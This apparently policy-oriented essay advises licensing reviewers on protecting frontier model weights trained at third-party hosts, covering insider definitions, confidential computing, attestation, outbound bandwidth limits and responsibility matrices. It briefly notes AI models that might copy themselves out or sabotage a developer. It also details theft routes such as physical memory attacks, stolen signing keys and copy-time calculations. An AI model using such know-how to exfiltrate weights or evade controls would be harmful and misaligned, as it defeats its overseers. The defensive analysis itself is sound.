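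Anthropic kept the old definition in its February 2026 risk report, with sophisticated insiders out of scope and corporate espionage in scope, but changed its reason for excluding the insiders. In 2025 it argued that the threats did not warrant protection against them. In 2026 it wrote that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A reviewer should treat the first reason as a judgement about risk that the licensing body may share or reject, and the second as an admission that the protection does not exist.

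*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's summary, shows that the exclusion was still in place in August. Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders, or states using new chains of undisclosed flaws. It also expected the problem to grow as it took on computing from providers of "uneven security maturity". The public version of Anthropic's report withholds caveats on six of the ten listed controls and doesn't identify the six. Withholding this information from the public is reasonable, but a licensing body would need all of it.

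For future models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends a much higher standard to the whole industry. Security should be roughly at SL4, and even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. "Other insiders" suggests a group wider than employees. But the controls Anthropic describes apply to "employees and contractors", up to the developer's own chief executive, and Anthropic doesn't mention the host's chief executive.

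### When the host is a rival

Habryka's scenario depends partly on the host's motive, and some hosts now have an obvious one because they compete with their customers. In 2026 SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, agreed to rent computers to Anthropic and Google, both direct competitors. Google also hosts Anthropic, a rival, so the same company can be the host in one agreement and the customer in another.

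A rival host has good reasons not to steal a customer's model weights. One of Habryka's critics argued that theft from a customer would be a serious crime, that executives could go to prison and that the damage to the company would far exceed the gain. If caught, the host would also lose rent and other customers. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain. He argued that theft could start to look attractive to a company whose share price depends heavily on having the best model and which thinks its chance of being caught is below 10 per cent.

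The chance of detection matters most here, and a host that competes with the developer is harder to catch than an ordinary thief. A criminal who steals weights has to sell them or run the model, and either might attract attention. A rival host could study the structure of the weights, or use the stolen model privately to produce training data, and release only its own improved product. Because the developer might never find proof, the threat of prosecution deters a rival host less, and a reviewer shouldn't accept the host's commercial interest as a control.

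Company filings are a natural place to look for the terms of such agreements, but they have a limited use in a security review. Companies write them for investors, who care about price, capacity, duration and the right to cancel. The last of these does bear on security. If Host B can end the agreement at short notice, Developer A needs to know in advance who will remove the weights from Host B's storage and who will check. What ai.rud.is reports of Anthropic's public comments on the security of its newer computing is general and names no provider. For a rival host, a reviewer would need the contract itself, and in particular the terms on:

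- whether anyone who works on the host's own models can enter the developer's halls or use the management plane;
- the monitoring data that the host collects, and which of its teams can see it;
- the developer's right to install its own cameras, locks and logs, and to inspect without notice;
- the person at the host who must approve unusual access, and whether that person also answers for the host's models.

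The first and last of these are forms of separation inside the host. Separation makes a secret theft harder because more people have to take part, but the host's chief executive has authority over all of them. Only measures that the host cannot override, such as confidential computing, might protect the weights from leaders determined to steal them.

A rule that binds both companies could also reduce the danger. Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights, and a training licence might look like such a regime. But this assumes that a responsible rival would do little harm with a stolen model, and a licensing body may have other reasons to prevent theft. A reviewer should still count the rival as a threat unless the licence binds it as a host as well as a developer.

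### Digital escorts on US defence systems

A host's staff may also be subject to a government other than the host's own. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The department's rules restricted access to people in the United States with the right status, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, take instructions from the engineers and enter the commands.

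This arrangement resembles the two-person rule in many weight security plans, but the escorts often knew far less than the engineers they supervised, and some told ProPublica that they could not tell whether a command was malicious. The foreign engineers could not enter commands themselves, but nobody had real control over what the commands did. ProPublica did not report that an engineer had stolen or damaged anything, so the case is evidence of weak supervision, not of a breach.

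The paperwork matters just as much for a licence. ProPublica obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department in 2025. In it, Microsoft mentioned escorted access but did not say that the people under escort included engineers in China. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the escort system to the government. A reviewer could approve an accurate sentence about escorts without knowing who was giving the instructions.

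Within days of the arrangement becoming public, Microsoft said that engineers in China would no longer provide technical support for the department's cloud systems. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit of the programme and a separate investigation by the department. The department then tightened its rules for cloud contractors, and in December Congress passed a law banning such access from China and several other countries.

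Developer A should ask about remote staff as well as people in the building. Host B might keep every server in one country and still rely on a firmware specialist in another. A specialist who misused that access would count as a dishonest technician if acting alone, or as an arm of a government if acting under its orders. An escort who didn't understand the work couldn't stop the specialist in either case. A reviewer should therefore ask for the location and employer of everyone who can prepare or enter a command, and ask what qualifies the person entering it to refuse.

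### How the EU Code treats insiders

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models set a *security goal* that names the attackers their defences must stop. The goal must include non-state outside attackers and insider threats. A developer therefore can't exclude every insider with real access, as Anthropic's ASL-3 did, and still claim to have covered insider threats.

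The Code also counts more kinds of insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves out or sabotage the company. It recommends background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights, *or might reasonably obtain it*. This test is based on what someone could do rather than what they have permission to do, which was Karnofsky's test. For example, a technician at Host B has no permission to read Developer A's weights but might reasonably obtain them from a discarded disk.

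Host staff could still go unvetted. Host B is a contractor of Developer A, but its technicians are Host B's employees, and some may work for a subcontracted repair firm. The Code's commitments also bind the developer, which has no direct power to vet another company's workforce and may have no legal right to see the results. Background checks also apply only to individuals, so they don't address a decision by Host B's board.

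### Wording for a licence application

A security plan that sorts everyone into employees and outsiders could miss people who work for suppliers, who are neither. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used models outside their assigned work, including one of the most capable. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out.

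A licensing body could avoid the problem by supplying its own definition instead of accepting the applicant's. The following wording is an invented example:

> An insider is any person, account or automated system that has, or could reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to equipment that stores, processes or carries them. Anyone who can grant or order such access is also an insider. It does not matter who employs the person or whether the developer authorised the access. A host itself is also a possible attacker, and the plan must address a theft that its management orders or a government compels.

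The second sentence covers executives, who may never touch a server. The last sentence prevents a whole company from dropping out of scope because its staff count as insiders, which is the result Habryka objected to. It doesn't require the developer to defend against every host at every level. An applicant may still exclude a case, but it should have to name the group, the employer and the approximate number of people, and say whether it considers the risk small or the protection unachievable.

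In the example run, Developer A might write that its plan covers 60 repair technicians at Host B, 25 at a contractor, and 12 administrators of the management plane, all at SL3. It might add that the plan would not stop a theft ordered by Host B's chief executive, because no available control would reliably do so. If the licensing body has set SL4 for the run, that gap is a reason to refuse the licence or require a different host. At SL3, the gap would still need to be addressed, because Host B builds its own models.

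## Reduce what the developer must trust the host to do

Developer A cannot vet Host B's chief executive, but it can reduce what anyone at Host B would gain from reading a disk or a server's memory. For example, if Developer A encrypts each checkpoint before it reaches Host B's storage, a reviewer can worry less about how carefully Host B wipes old disks. Each protection the developer enforces itself leaves one fewer host control to review. Most of these protections also require trusting another party, usually a chip manufacturer.

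### Keys that the host does not hold

Encryption reduces what must be kept secret from a file of many terabytes to a key of perhaps 32 bytes. Anyone with both the key and the encrypted file can read the weights, so a plan has to specify where the key is kept and who can use it. Companies usually keep keys in a key management service, a system that decrypts data or releases keys for approved requests and logs each use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for running trained models on someone else's computers, compares three places to put this service.

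The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the host's own key service, but this leaves the host able to decrypt the weights. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt them after a simple change to the service's rules. The second option is to keep the key on a machine that the developer owns, possibly at a different cloud company. The host then doesn't hold the key, but the developer has to build a secure key service and protect the connection to it.

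The third option is to generate the key inside protected hardware and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. This option is difficult to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage for the key.

In the example run, the second option suits the backups well because Developer A can keep the machine that holds the decryption key offline until someone needs to restore a backup. The option is harder to use for Host B's servers, which restart after faults and must read a checkpoint each time, so the key service has to stay online. Host C's encrypted copies are still worth guarding, since a thief could store them and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail.

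### Protecting the weights while the chips use them

A developer-held key protects stored files, but the chips need readable weights to train. Confidential computing extends the protection to weights in use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works on a server with eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips and Intel processors. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the host's software never has. The AI chips start in a matching mode, so the links between the processor and the chips, and among the chips, carry only encrypted data.

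An engineer who reached such a server through its management controller should find only encrypted memory. This would remove many of the ways Host B could read the weights, although Host B could still switch the machines off. Because Host B supplies bare metal without virtual machines, Developer A would have to run the confidential virtual machines itself, probably after Host B had switched on the necessary features in the firmware.

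The AI chip also can't protect itself alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, points out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chip relies on the main processor's protected environment to isolate memory and verify code. A flaw in an Intel processor could therefore expose weights on an NVIDIA chip. The draft calls for AI chips that can block the host's access whatever the host's software does. According to the draft, current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data.

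Support also varies by manufacturer. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, reports that Google's own AI chips did not yet offer confidential computing, and that Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. An application should state the protection for each type of chip in the run, because a thief would target the least protected type.

### How attestation controls the key

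Developer A also needs to know that the machine requesting its key really has these protections. Remote attestation provides a signed statement of what the machine has loaded. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, adapted here to the example run, the process has six steps:

1. Developer A builds the program and records its measurement, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
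2. Host B's server loads the program into the protected environment, and the hardware measures what it has loaded.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and a temporary public key. On a Blackwell server, the processor and the AI chip each produce a report.
4. Developer A's key service checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the measurement is on its approved list.
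5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that protected environment can open it.
6. The program decrypts the checkpoint and starts work.

The hardware signs a statement of what is running on the server, the developer checks it, and the host only passes the messages along. Developer A no longer has to take Host B's word for what is running, but it does have to trust that Intel and NVIDIA built the chips correctly and kept their signing keys safe.

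Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that sends the weights to an attacker would pass if it were on the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that all parties be able to audit the source code, and that a second party build the program independently and compare the result. These checks are practical for inference (running a finished model), where the protected program mainly loads and runs the model and may rarely change. Training code changes often, and each change needs a new entry on the approved list, where anyone who can add an entry can in effect release the key.

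For a plan that relies on attestation, a reviewer would ask to see:

- the approved list, with the source code for each entry and the result of an independent build;
- the people who can change the list or the key service's rules, and whose approval they need;
- a live test in which the developer alters the program and the key service refuses to release the key, repeated with the hardware in debugging mode;
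- the log of key releases, compared with the times at which servers started;
- the date on which each outdated version lost access, because an attacker could bring back an old version with a known flaw.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of exchange. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a way for model builders to decide when and where someone can decrypt their weights. The standard adds a single-use challenge to the steps above so that an attacker can't replay an old report. The key service also checks for revoked certificates. The builder can withdraw access later, but that wouldn't help against someone who had already copied the decrypted weights.

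Outsiders can verify less than OPAQUE says it has done. The company reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, an older AI chip, and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. In the public demonstration, both sides of the exchange run in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the public test suite use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the AI chip. Pogorelec notes that passing them confirms the code's logic, and that the hardware needs a separate test on the machine the builder plans to use.

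The Weight Custody Manifest is a developer preview of a standard for finished models that a builder sends to a customer's infrastructure. A licensing body could borrow its format for stating the conditions of key release, which would make applications easier to compare. But the licensing body shouldn't accept compatibility with the manifest as evidence that a training cluster is secure.

### AWS's claim of no operator access

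AWS offers a different kind of protection with its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its modern servers. AWS says there is no mechanism for "any system or person" to log in to these servers or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Its engineers maintain the servers through a limited set of logged commands, none of which can reveal customer data. AWS accepts that this makes subtle faults harder to diagnose, because engineers can't investigate them on the live machine and may have to reproduce them on separate equipment. AWS now makes the same claim about data that customers send to AI chips.

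NCC Group's finding that the design had no gaps, which came up in the dispute over Anthropic's security, rests on a limited review that AWS commissioned in late 2022. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (French edition), Redford and Kuan (2023) upheld all seven of AWS's claims, including that no employee can log in to a host and that AWS logs all administrative access. They worked mainly from AWS documents and interviews with the Nitro team, did no hands-on testing, and could not confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. The review excluded the hypervisor (the virtualisation software), the firmware, the Nitro cards and physical security, and none of the seven claims mentions AI chips.

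The review is reasonable evidence that a curious engineer could not simply log in and look around. It offers much less assurance against a decision by AWS itself to gain access. Nitro servers run only software that AWS has tested and signed, and Redford and Kuan concluded that no malicious operator or developer could insert unauthorised code, but AWS could authorise such code if its executives ordered it. The review gives no assurance about later changes of policy, "choisis ou contraints" (chosen or forced), which would include changes compelled by a government.

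AWS also designs the Nitro hardware, so a customer who relies on Nitro attestation must trust the host's statement about itself. On Host B's servers, Intel or NVIDIA would sign the attestation, and neither has a stake in the hosting contract.

In 2026 AWS announced a machine-checked mathematical proof that a new component keeps virtual machines apart (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). The proof is 330,000 lines long (Wilson 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). It covers the commands that start, run and stop a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The component is available on servers with Graviton5, one of Amazon's general-purpose processors, so the proof doesn't yet cover clusters of AI chips. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

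AWS has also written the restrictions on operator access into its service terms, which gives a customer a contractual claim if those restrictions fail. An applicant should still list a Nitro-style design as a host control because the developer does not enforce it, although the evidence for it is better than for most host controls.

### From running models to training them

Confidential computing is more advanced for running models than for training them. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on private inference, reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production systems for confidential inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's guide does not cover training or the links between AI chips, though it suggests that a developer might want to keep SL4 and SL5 models confidential from the start of training, even from itself.

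The links between chips are the main difficulty, because chips in training constantly exchange results and must encrypt and decrypt each message. This slowed training severely in early measurements, but the slowdown is much smaller in recent ones.

| Study | Training test | Effect on the time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4 chips, average of several models | 8.7 times as long |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 chips, GPT-2-XL | 41.6 times as long, or 3 times after tuning |
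| Asad and Grunseid | 8 chips, 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13 per cent longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 chips, the same model, 8-bit numbers | 24 per cent longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 chips, model that uses only some of its weights at a time | 11 per cent longer |

The earlier figures come from Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They found that the number of messages to encrypt grew with the number of chips, and they reduced the overhead by combining many small messages into fewer large ones. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, compared the same machine with the protection on and off. The slowdown they measured came entirely from encrypted traffic between chips, and the calculations were not affected. Inference slowed by only about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system.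 The two studies used different models and software, so newer chips may not explain all of the improvement.

If the 13 per cent figure held across Developer A's cluster, 100,000 chips would do the work of about 88,500. The loss would probably be larger. Asad and Grunseid tested one server and did not measure traffic between servers, which they say is harder to protect. A network card normally places data straight into an AI chip's memory. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second.

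A 400-gigabit network card, a common size in training clusters, can move 50 gigabytes per second. In the example run, each chip holds 8 gigabytes of weights and must share about the same amount of results with the other copies. Sending those results once would take 0.8 seconds through the encrypted path instead of 0.16. The actual slowdown would depend on how much of the sending the cluster could do while the chips were calculating. A new industry standard should allow network cards to join the protected environment and restore the shortcut, but Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

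Developer A's 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers, and each server would have to pass attestation whenever the whole run restarted. Engineers would also lose some of the tools they use to find slow code, because confidential mode disables detailed measurements that could leak data.

A licensing body that required confidential computing throughout a frontier training run today would be relying on measurements from eight chips. For now, it could more safely require developer-held keys for all stored checkpoints, and confidential computing for any copy that runs on a few servers, such as one the developer is testing during the run. It could ask for measurements from a trial across many servers before deciding whether to require confidential computing on the main cluster.

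### Physical attacks and the 2026 hardware

Commercial chip makers do not promise to stop someone who can open the server. Thiergart and colleagues note that the chip makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. In 2025, academic researchers defeated the processors' memory protection by fitting a small device between a server's processor and its memory, in attacks they named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In some cases they also recovered the secret keys that sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to prevent such attacks.

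A stolen signing key is worse than one exposed server because its holder can sign a false report on a machine with no protection, and the key service may then release the weights. Pogorelec describes the same limit in the Weight Custody Manifest, where a valid signature can come from either an authorised key or one that an attacker has extracted. Developer A could reduce this risk by accepting reports only from the individual chips registered for its run. A key taken from another server would then be useless, but Host B's technicians have access to the registered chips.

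The protection against Host B's staff therefore depends partly on Host B's guards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that, for SL4 and SL5, RAND expects the protected environment to resist physical attack. Commercial chips alone can't meet that expectation, so an applicant that uses them would need to add locked cages, seals and cameras, preferably its own. The applicant should state in the plan who could remove them.

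NVIDIA's 2026 hardware closes part of the gap. StorageReview describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, as the first to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing across a whole rack, with encryption on every internal link. NVIDIA says the chips are in full production. The rack also uses NVIDIA's own processors, so a developer would depend on fewer manufacturers than with the Intel-based server that Asad and Grunseid tested.

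But each copy of Developer A's model needs 500 chips, or about seven of these racks, so its data would still have to cross the wider network. Encrypted links stop someone from reading that data by tapping a cable. The SL5 draft also calls for tamper protection in the parts of the chip where data is readable, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop. A reviewer should ask the manufacturer in writing whether its security claims for the exact chip model in the application cover physical attacks.

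### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Even if every other protection fails, someone stealing the weights over the network still has to move a large file. Thiergart and colleagues propose using hardware to limit how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. The limit works whether or not anyone notices the theft, as long as the weights are much larger than anything the run legitimately needs to send out.

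Developer A's weights take up 4 terabytes. A thief might compress each weight from 2 bytes to half a byte, which would shrink the file to 1 terabyte. Compression like this often reduces a model's ability only slightly.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 4 terabytes | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 9 hours | 2 hours |
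| 100 megabits per second | 3.7 days | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 37 days | 9 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could still finish within a 90-day run. Developer A would need a limit of about 4 megabits per second to make the full copy take longer than the run, and about 1 megabit per second for the compressed copy. A looser limit can still help if someone would notice the traffic within a few days, so a reviewer should compare the copying time with how quickly the companies have detected simulated thefts.

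A training run is a good candidate for a tight limit because it may need to send out little besides logs and measurements. The nightly backup is an exception, because sending a 28-terabyte checkpoint to Host C within 24 hours takes about 2.6 gigabits per second. A thief could use the same connection to take the weights in under four hours. Under the SL5 draft, such large transfers would go by encrypted physical media. Developer A could also keep its frequent backups inside the limited area and send a disk to Host C once a week. Training one model across several distant sites would be much harder to fit within the limit, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that it may be infeasible.

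The plan must also specify who owns the device that enforces the limit. If the limit is a setting on Host B's router, anyone who controls the management plane can raise it. Developer A could install its own device, ideally one whose hardware cannot run faster than the limit, and keep it in a locked cabinet with a tamper alarm. Host B would still own the building and the cables, so it could run a new cable around the device. The storage and management networks may also have their own outside connections. A limit on one connection therefore protects the weights only if Host B can show that there is no other network route out, and it does not prevent someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

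### Duties that stay with the host

Even if Developer A used all of these protections, Host B would still have the duties in the table. Some of those duties would shrink if Developer A rented space for its own servers, because it could then maintain the firmware and replace parts itself.

| Host's duty | Why the developer cannot take it over |
|---|---|
| Guard the halls and supervise everyone who touches a server | Someone with physical access may be able to defeat memory encryption and extract signing keys |
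| Update the firmware and keep its protective settings on | Host B runs the management controllers, and confidential computing depends on sound firmware |
| Record every chip that it fits, removes or repairs | Developer A needs this record to keep its list of registered chips accurate |
| Hold removed parts securely until their destruction | A part may contain a signing key or data that nobody encrypted |
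| Keep other tenants out of the network and rule out unlisted connections | Host B owns the cables and runs the network fabric |
| Maintain power, cooling and working equipment | Encryption does not prevent anyone from switching off a machine or deleting a file |
| Report break-ins, missing equipment and, where the law allows, government orders | Host B may be the only company that knows about them |

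## Assign every control to the developer, the host or both

A duty such as "guard the halls" is too broad for a reviewer to check. Host B hires the guards, a landlord may own the outer fence, and Developer A may have its own people in the building. If someone walks out with a disk, each company can claim that another should have stopped them. A responsibility matrix splits such duties into single controls, each with its own row showing the company responsible for it.

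Company names alone are not enough. The *owner* of a control is the company that answers to the licensing body if the control fails. The *operator* is the company whose staff or machines carry it out. For example, Host B may own the destruction of old disks but pay a contractor to shred them. A usable row also needs:

- the site and equipment that the control covers;
- any setting that the customer has to make before the control works;
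- the evidence that it works;
- the party that would notice a failure, and how soon;
- the contract clause that obliges the operator to do the work.

### Common, hybrid and system-specific controls

Much of the vocabulary comes from NIST, the US standards agency, whose SP 800-53 catalogue lists more than a thousand security and privacy controls, counting refinements. A *common control* protects several systems, which inherit it from whoever runs the control. The guards at Host B's gate are a common control because they protect every tenant. A *system-specific control*, such as Developer A's list of people who may export weights, is the responsibility of the system's owner. A *hybrid control* is part common and part system-specific. For example, Host B's plan for handling a break-in might cover everything up to calling Developer A, which then follows its own plan.

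A common control that Developer A inherits from Host B is only as strong as Host B made it. Guards who satisfy Host B's ordinary tenants may fall short of SL4, and a matrix that marks the control "inherited" may not show the gap.

Hybrid controls cause more trouble. A reviewer who reads "shared" learns that both companies do something, but not what. The remedy is to split the row until each part has one owner. "Destroy failed disks: shared" could become four rows:

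| Control | Owner |
|---|---|
| Encrypt every checkpoint before it reaches a disk, and keep the key away from Host B | Developer A |
| Record the serial number of each disk removed and lock the disk away | Host B |
| Shred the disk on site while a second person watches | Host B, through its contractor |
| Compare the shredding records each week with the disks that have left the cluster | Developer A |

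The control in the last row would detect a failure in the two above it. A matrix that lists only preventive controls often lacks such a row, so a missing disk may go unnoticed.

### Written allocation in other industries

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has long used a customer responsibility matrix in which each row is a NIST control. For each control, the cloud company states whether a government customer can inherit all, part or none of it, and describes what the customer still has to do. At the programme's highest level, the matrix has about 400 rows.

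A companion sheet records where each control comes from. One label marks controls that the cloud company built but the customer must configure, and another marks controls for which the customer must supply its own equipment or software. A third marks controls that the cloud company inherits from an approved cloud that it runs on. A neocloud in a rented building would need a similar label for its landlord's controls.

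The cloud company writes this matrix for its government customers in general. Developer A and Host B would need one that reflects their own contract, with extra columns for evidence and for who would notice a failure.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is stricter about getting both sides to commit. It requires a shop that accepts cards to keep a record of which requirements each service provider meets, which the shop meets itself and which they share. The provider must supply that information on request and acknowledge its responsibilities in writing. The shop must check each provider's compliance at least once a year.

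These rules also cover providers that never hold card data but could affect its security. Host B would be in a similar position if Developer A encrypted everything and kept the keys. A licensing body could use the same test, so that a host can't avoid being assigned controls in the matrix by saying that it cannot read the weights.

### Frameworks written for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) classifies controls by ownership and distinguishes five roles. Developer A would be a model provider, and Hosts B and C would be cloud service providers. The other three roles are for companies that run AI platforms, build applications or use AI services. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), the current version has 247 controls, 13 of which cover model security, including the protection of weights.

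The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) clearly cover the host's role in training. Auditors check the storage, networks and access controls that support a training pipeline, and the physical security of the buildings. Another control calls for comparing digital fingerprints of checkpoints to detect unauthorised changes, at least once a year or whenever a model changes hands. Developer A saves a checkpoint every hour, and a yearly check could miss a 90-day run altogether.

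Secrecy gets less attention, and none of the thirteen specifications names keeping weights secret as its purpose. Auditors do check encryption and access to stored model files, but under a control for scanning those files for vulnerabilities. The host guidelines for these thirteen controls mention weights only once, in reference to open-weight models, which anyone can download. For developers, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* are more specific and call for records of interactions with model weights, including failed attempts.

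The matrix is more useful for assigning controls. Hosts are expected to mark each control as their own, the customer's or inherited from a supplier, and to keep an inventory of their suppliers. A reviewer could start by asking Host B for the marked controls and the inventory. But anyone copying rows from the guidelines should read them first, because under a control for logging what AI models produce, the Cloud Security Alliance gives instructions on synchronising clocks.

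The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, bases its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) on the principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party. In its example, an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data. The model's maker is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the trick, the cloud company for the barriers between tenants, the application's developer for checking inputs, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot for the data the chatbot could reach. Responsibility for a theft of weights could be divided in the same way, since a theft would usually involve several failures.

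CoSAI does not apply its principle consistently. Its list of evidence names both the cloud provider and the model provider as accountable for the platform layer. A summary table for rented infrastructure marks the same layers as both fully the customer's and managed by the provider. CoSAI also makes the cloud provider accountable for computing infrastructure, but includes "secure training infrastructure" among the responsibilities of model developers. Developer A and Host B could each cite the framework to argue that the other should have secured the cluster.

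CoSAI also omits weights and mentions model theft only in a sample prompt for an AI assistant. It leaves the consequences of a failure to laws, contracts and company policy.

| Scheme | Form of allocation | Covers training? | Covers secrecy of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's catalogue | Common, hybrid or system-specific | Only as ordinary computing | Only as ordinary data |
| US government cloud matrix | What the customer inherits and what it must do | Only as ordinary computing | Only as ordinary data |
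| Payment card rules | Written record, with duties on both sides | No | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance | An owner for every control | Yes | Partly |
| CoSAI | One accountable party per component | Yes, with conflicting entries | No |

Standards for training sites are starting to appear. NIST has drafted a guide to AI data centre security, SP 800-239, which covers training and the use of finished models. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, advises companies to ask NIST for flexibility on responsibilities, so any division of duties in the draft could change. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published a security baseline for the computing platforms that host AI training, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026).

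### Who "the organization" is in the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers both training and the secrecy of weights in detail. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, is an overlay on NIST's catalogue: it keeps NIST's wording and adds instructions for protecting frontier models. Its roughly 40 controls all involve things that take a long time to prepare, such as special buildings and new chip features. Later versions are due to add most of the controls from existing high-security standards. The aim is to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

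Most developers were far from that level when Thiergart (2025) estimated, in the conference talk *Security*, that they were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A licensing body could still use the draft's controls at lower levels, with less demanding requirements.

The draft gives most duties to "the organization", NIST's usual term, without specifying which company that is when a developer rents someone else's site. The context often suggests the developer, because the organisation decides which models need protection. But the organisation also builds the walls, controls the doors and vets everyone who enters, and in the example run Host B does much of this. The drafters knew other companies would be involved, since data centre operators took part in the work.

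The words "host" and "developer" can also mislead a reviewer. In the draft, "host" means the computer that an AI chip is attached to. In NIST's wording, "developer" means whoever builds a system or component, which could be NVIDIA or Host B. Anyone who copies a control into a responsibility matrix should replace all three words with company names.

The missing definition matters most when someone has to approve the site. In the draft SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the construction rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. A government official accredits those rooms. Under the standard, a chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the site, but they do not specify whether this would be the developer's employee or the host's.

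If Developer A's security officer signs, the approver does not operate the building and works for a company that wants the run to start. If Host B's site manager signs, Host B, which builds competing models, is approving its own work. The draft would allow either person to sign and does not require the two to agree. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

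A reviewer could ask Host B's manager and Developer A's officer to sign separate statements. The manager would confirm what Host B built and how it runs the site. The officer would confirm that the site meets the needs of this run and list any exceptions. The licensing body should still make its own decision.

One NIST control in the draft offers a starting point, because it requires purchase contracts to allocate responsibility for security or identify the responsible parties. The control covers services as well as equipment, so it can apply to hosting, but the draft's added instructions for it deal only with AI chips and shielded racks.

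### Ten controls in the example run

The table allocates ten of the SL5 Standard's controls in the example run. The allocation is invented, and another contract could reasonably divide some of the controls differently.

| Control | Owner | Operator | Evidence | Who detects a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation for operations on weights and their keys | Developer A | Developer A, through its key service | Approval log, and a test in which one person's request fails | Developer A |
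| No unescorted access without full vetting | Host B | Host B's guards | Entry log matched to the list of vetted people | Host B, and Developer A from its own record of entries |
| Screening of Host B's staff | Host B | A vetting firm | Date, level and result for each person | Developer A, when a check is missing or out of date |
| Insider threat programme at the site | Host B | Host B's security, legal and personnel teams | Records of joint exercises and suspended accounts | Host B, and Developer A during exercises |
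| Chips prove their identity before connecting | Developer A | Developer A, through its key service | Log of checks, and a test with an unregistered chip | Developer A |
| Protected key storage inside each chip | Developer A | Chip manufacturer, through its hardware | Manufacturer's written claims and a laboratory test | Possibly nobody |
| Only authorised code runs | Developer A | Developer A, with Host B submitting its own tools for approval | Approved list, and a test with an unsigned program | Developer A, from attestation records |
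| Acceptance tests on chips | Developer A | Independent laboratory working at Host B's site | Results by serial number | Developer A |
| Shielded racks | Host B | Host B and its installer | Measurements after installation and repairs | An independent tester |
| Duties passed to subcontractors | Host B | Host B's purchasing team | Supplier list and signed clauses | Developer A, by comparing the list with the people on site |

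Developer A would need matching rows for screening and insider threats among its own staff. Host C would need rows for the backups.

**People.** The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from those with ordinary office access to those with custody of the weights. People at the top level may enter protected areas unescorted, but two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, must be escorted by someone at that level.

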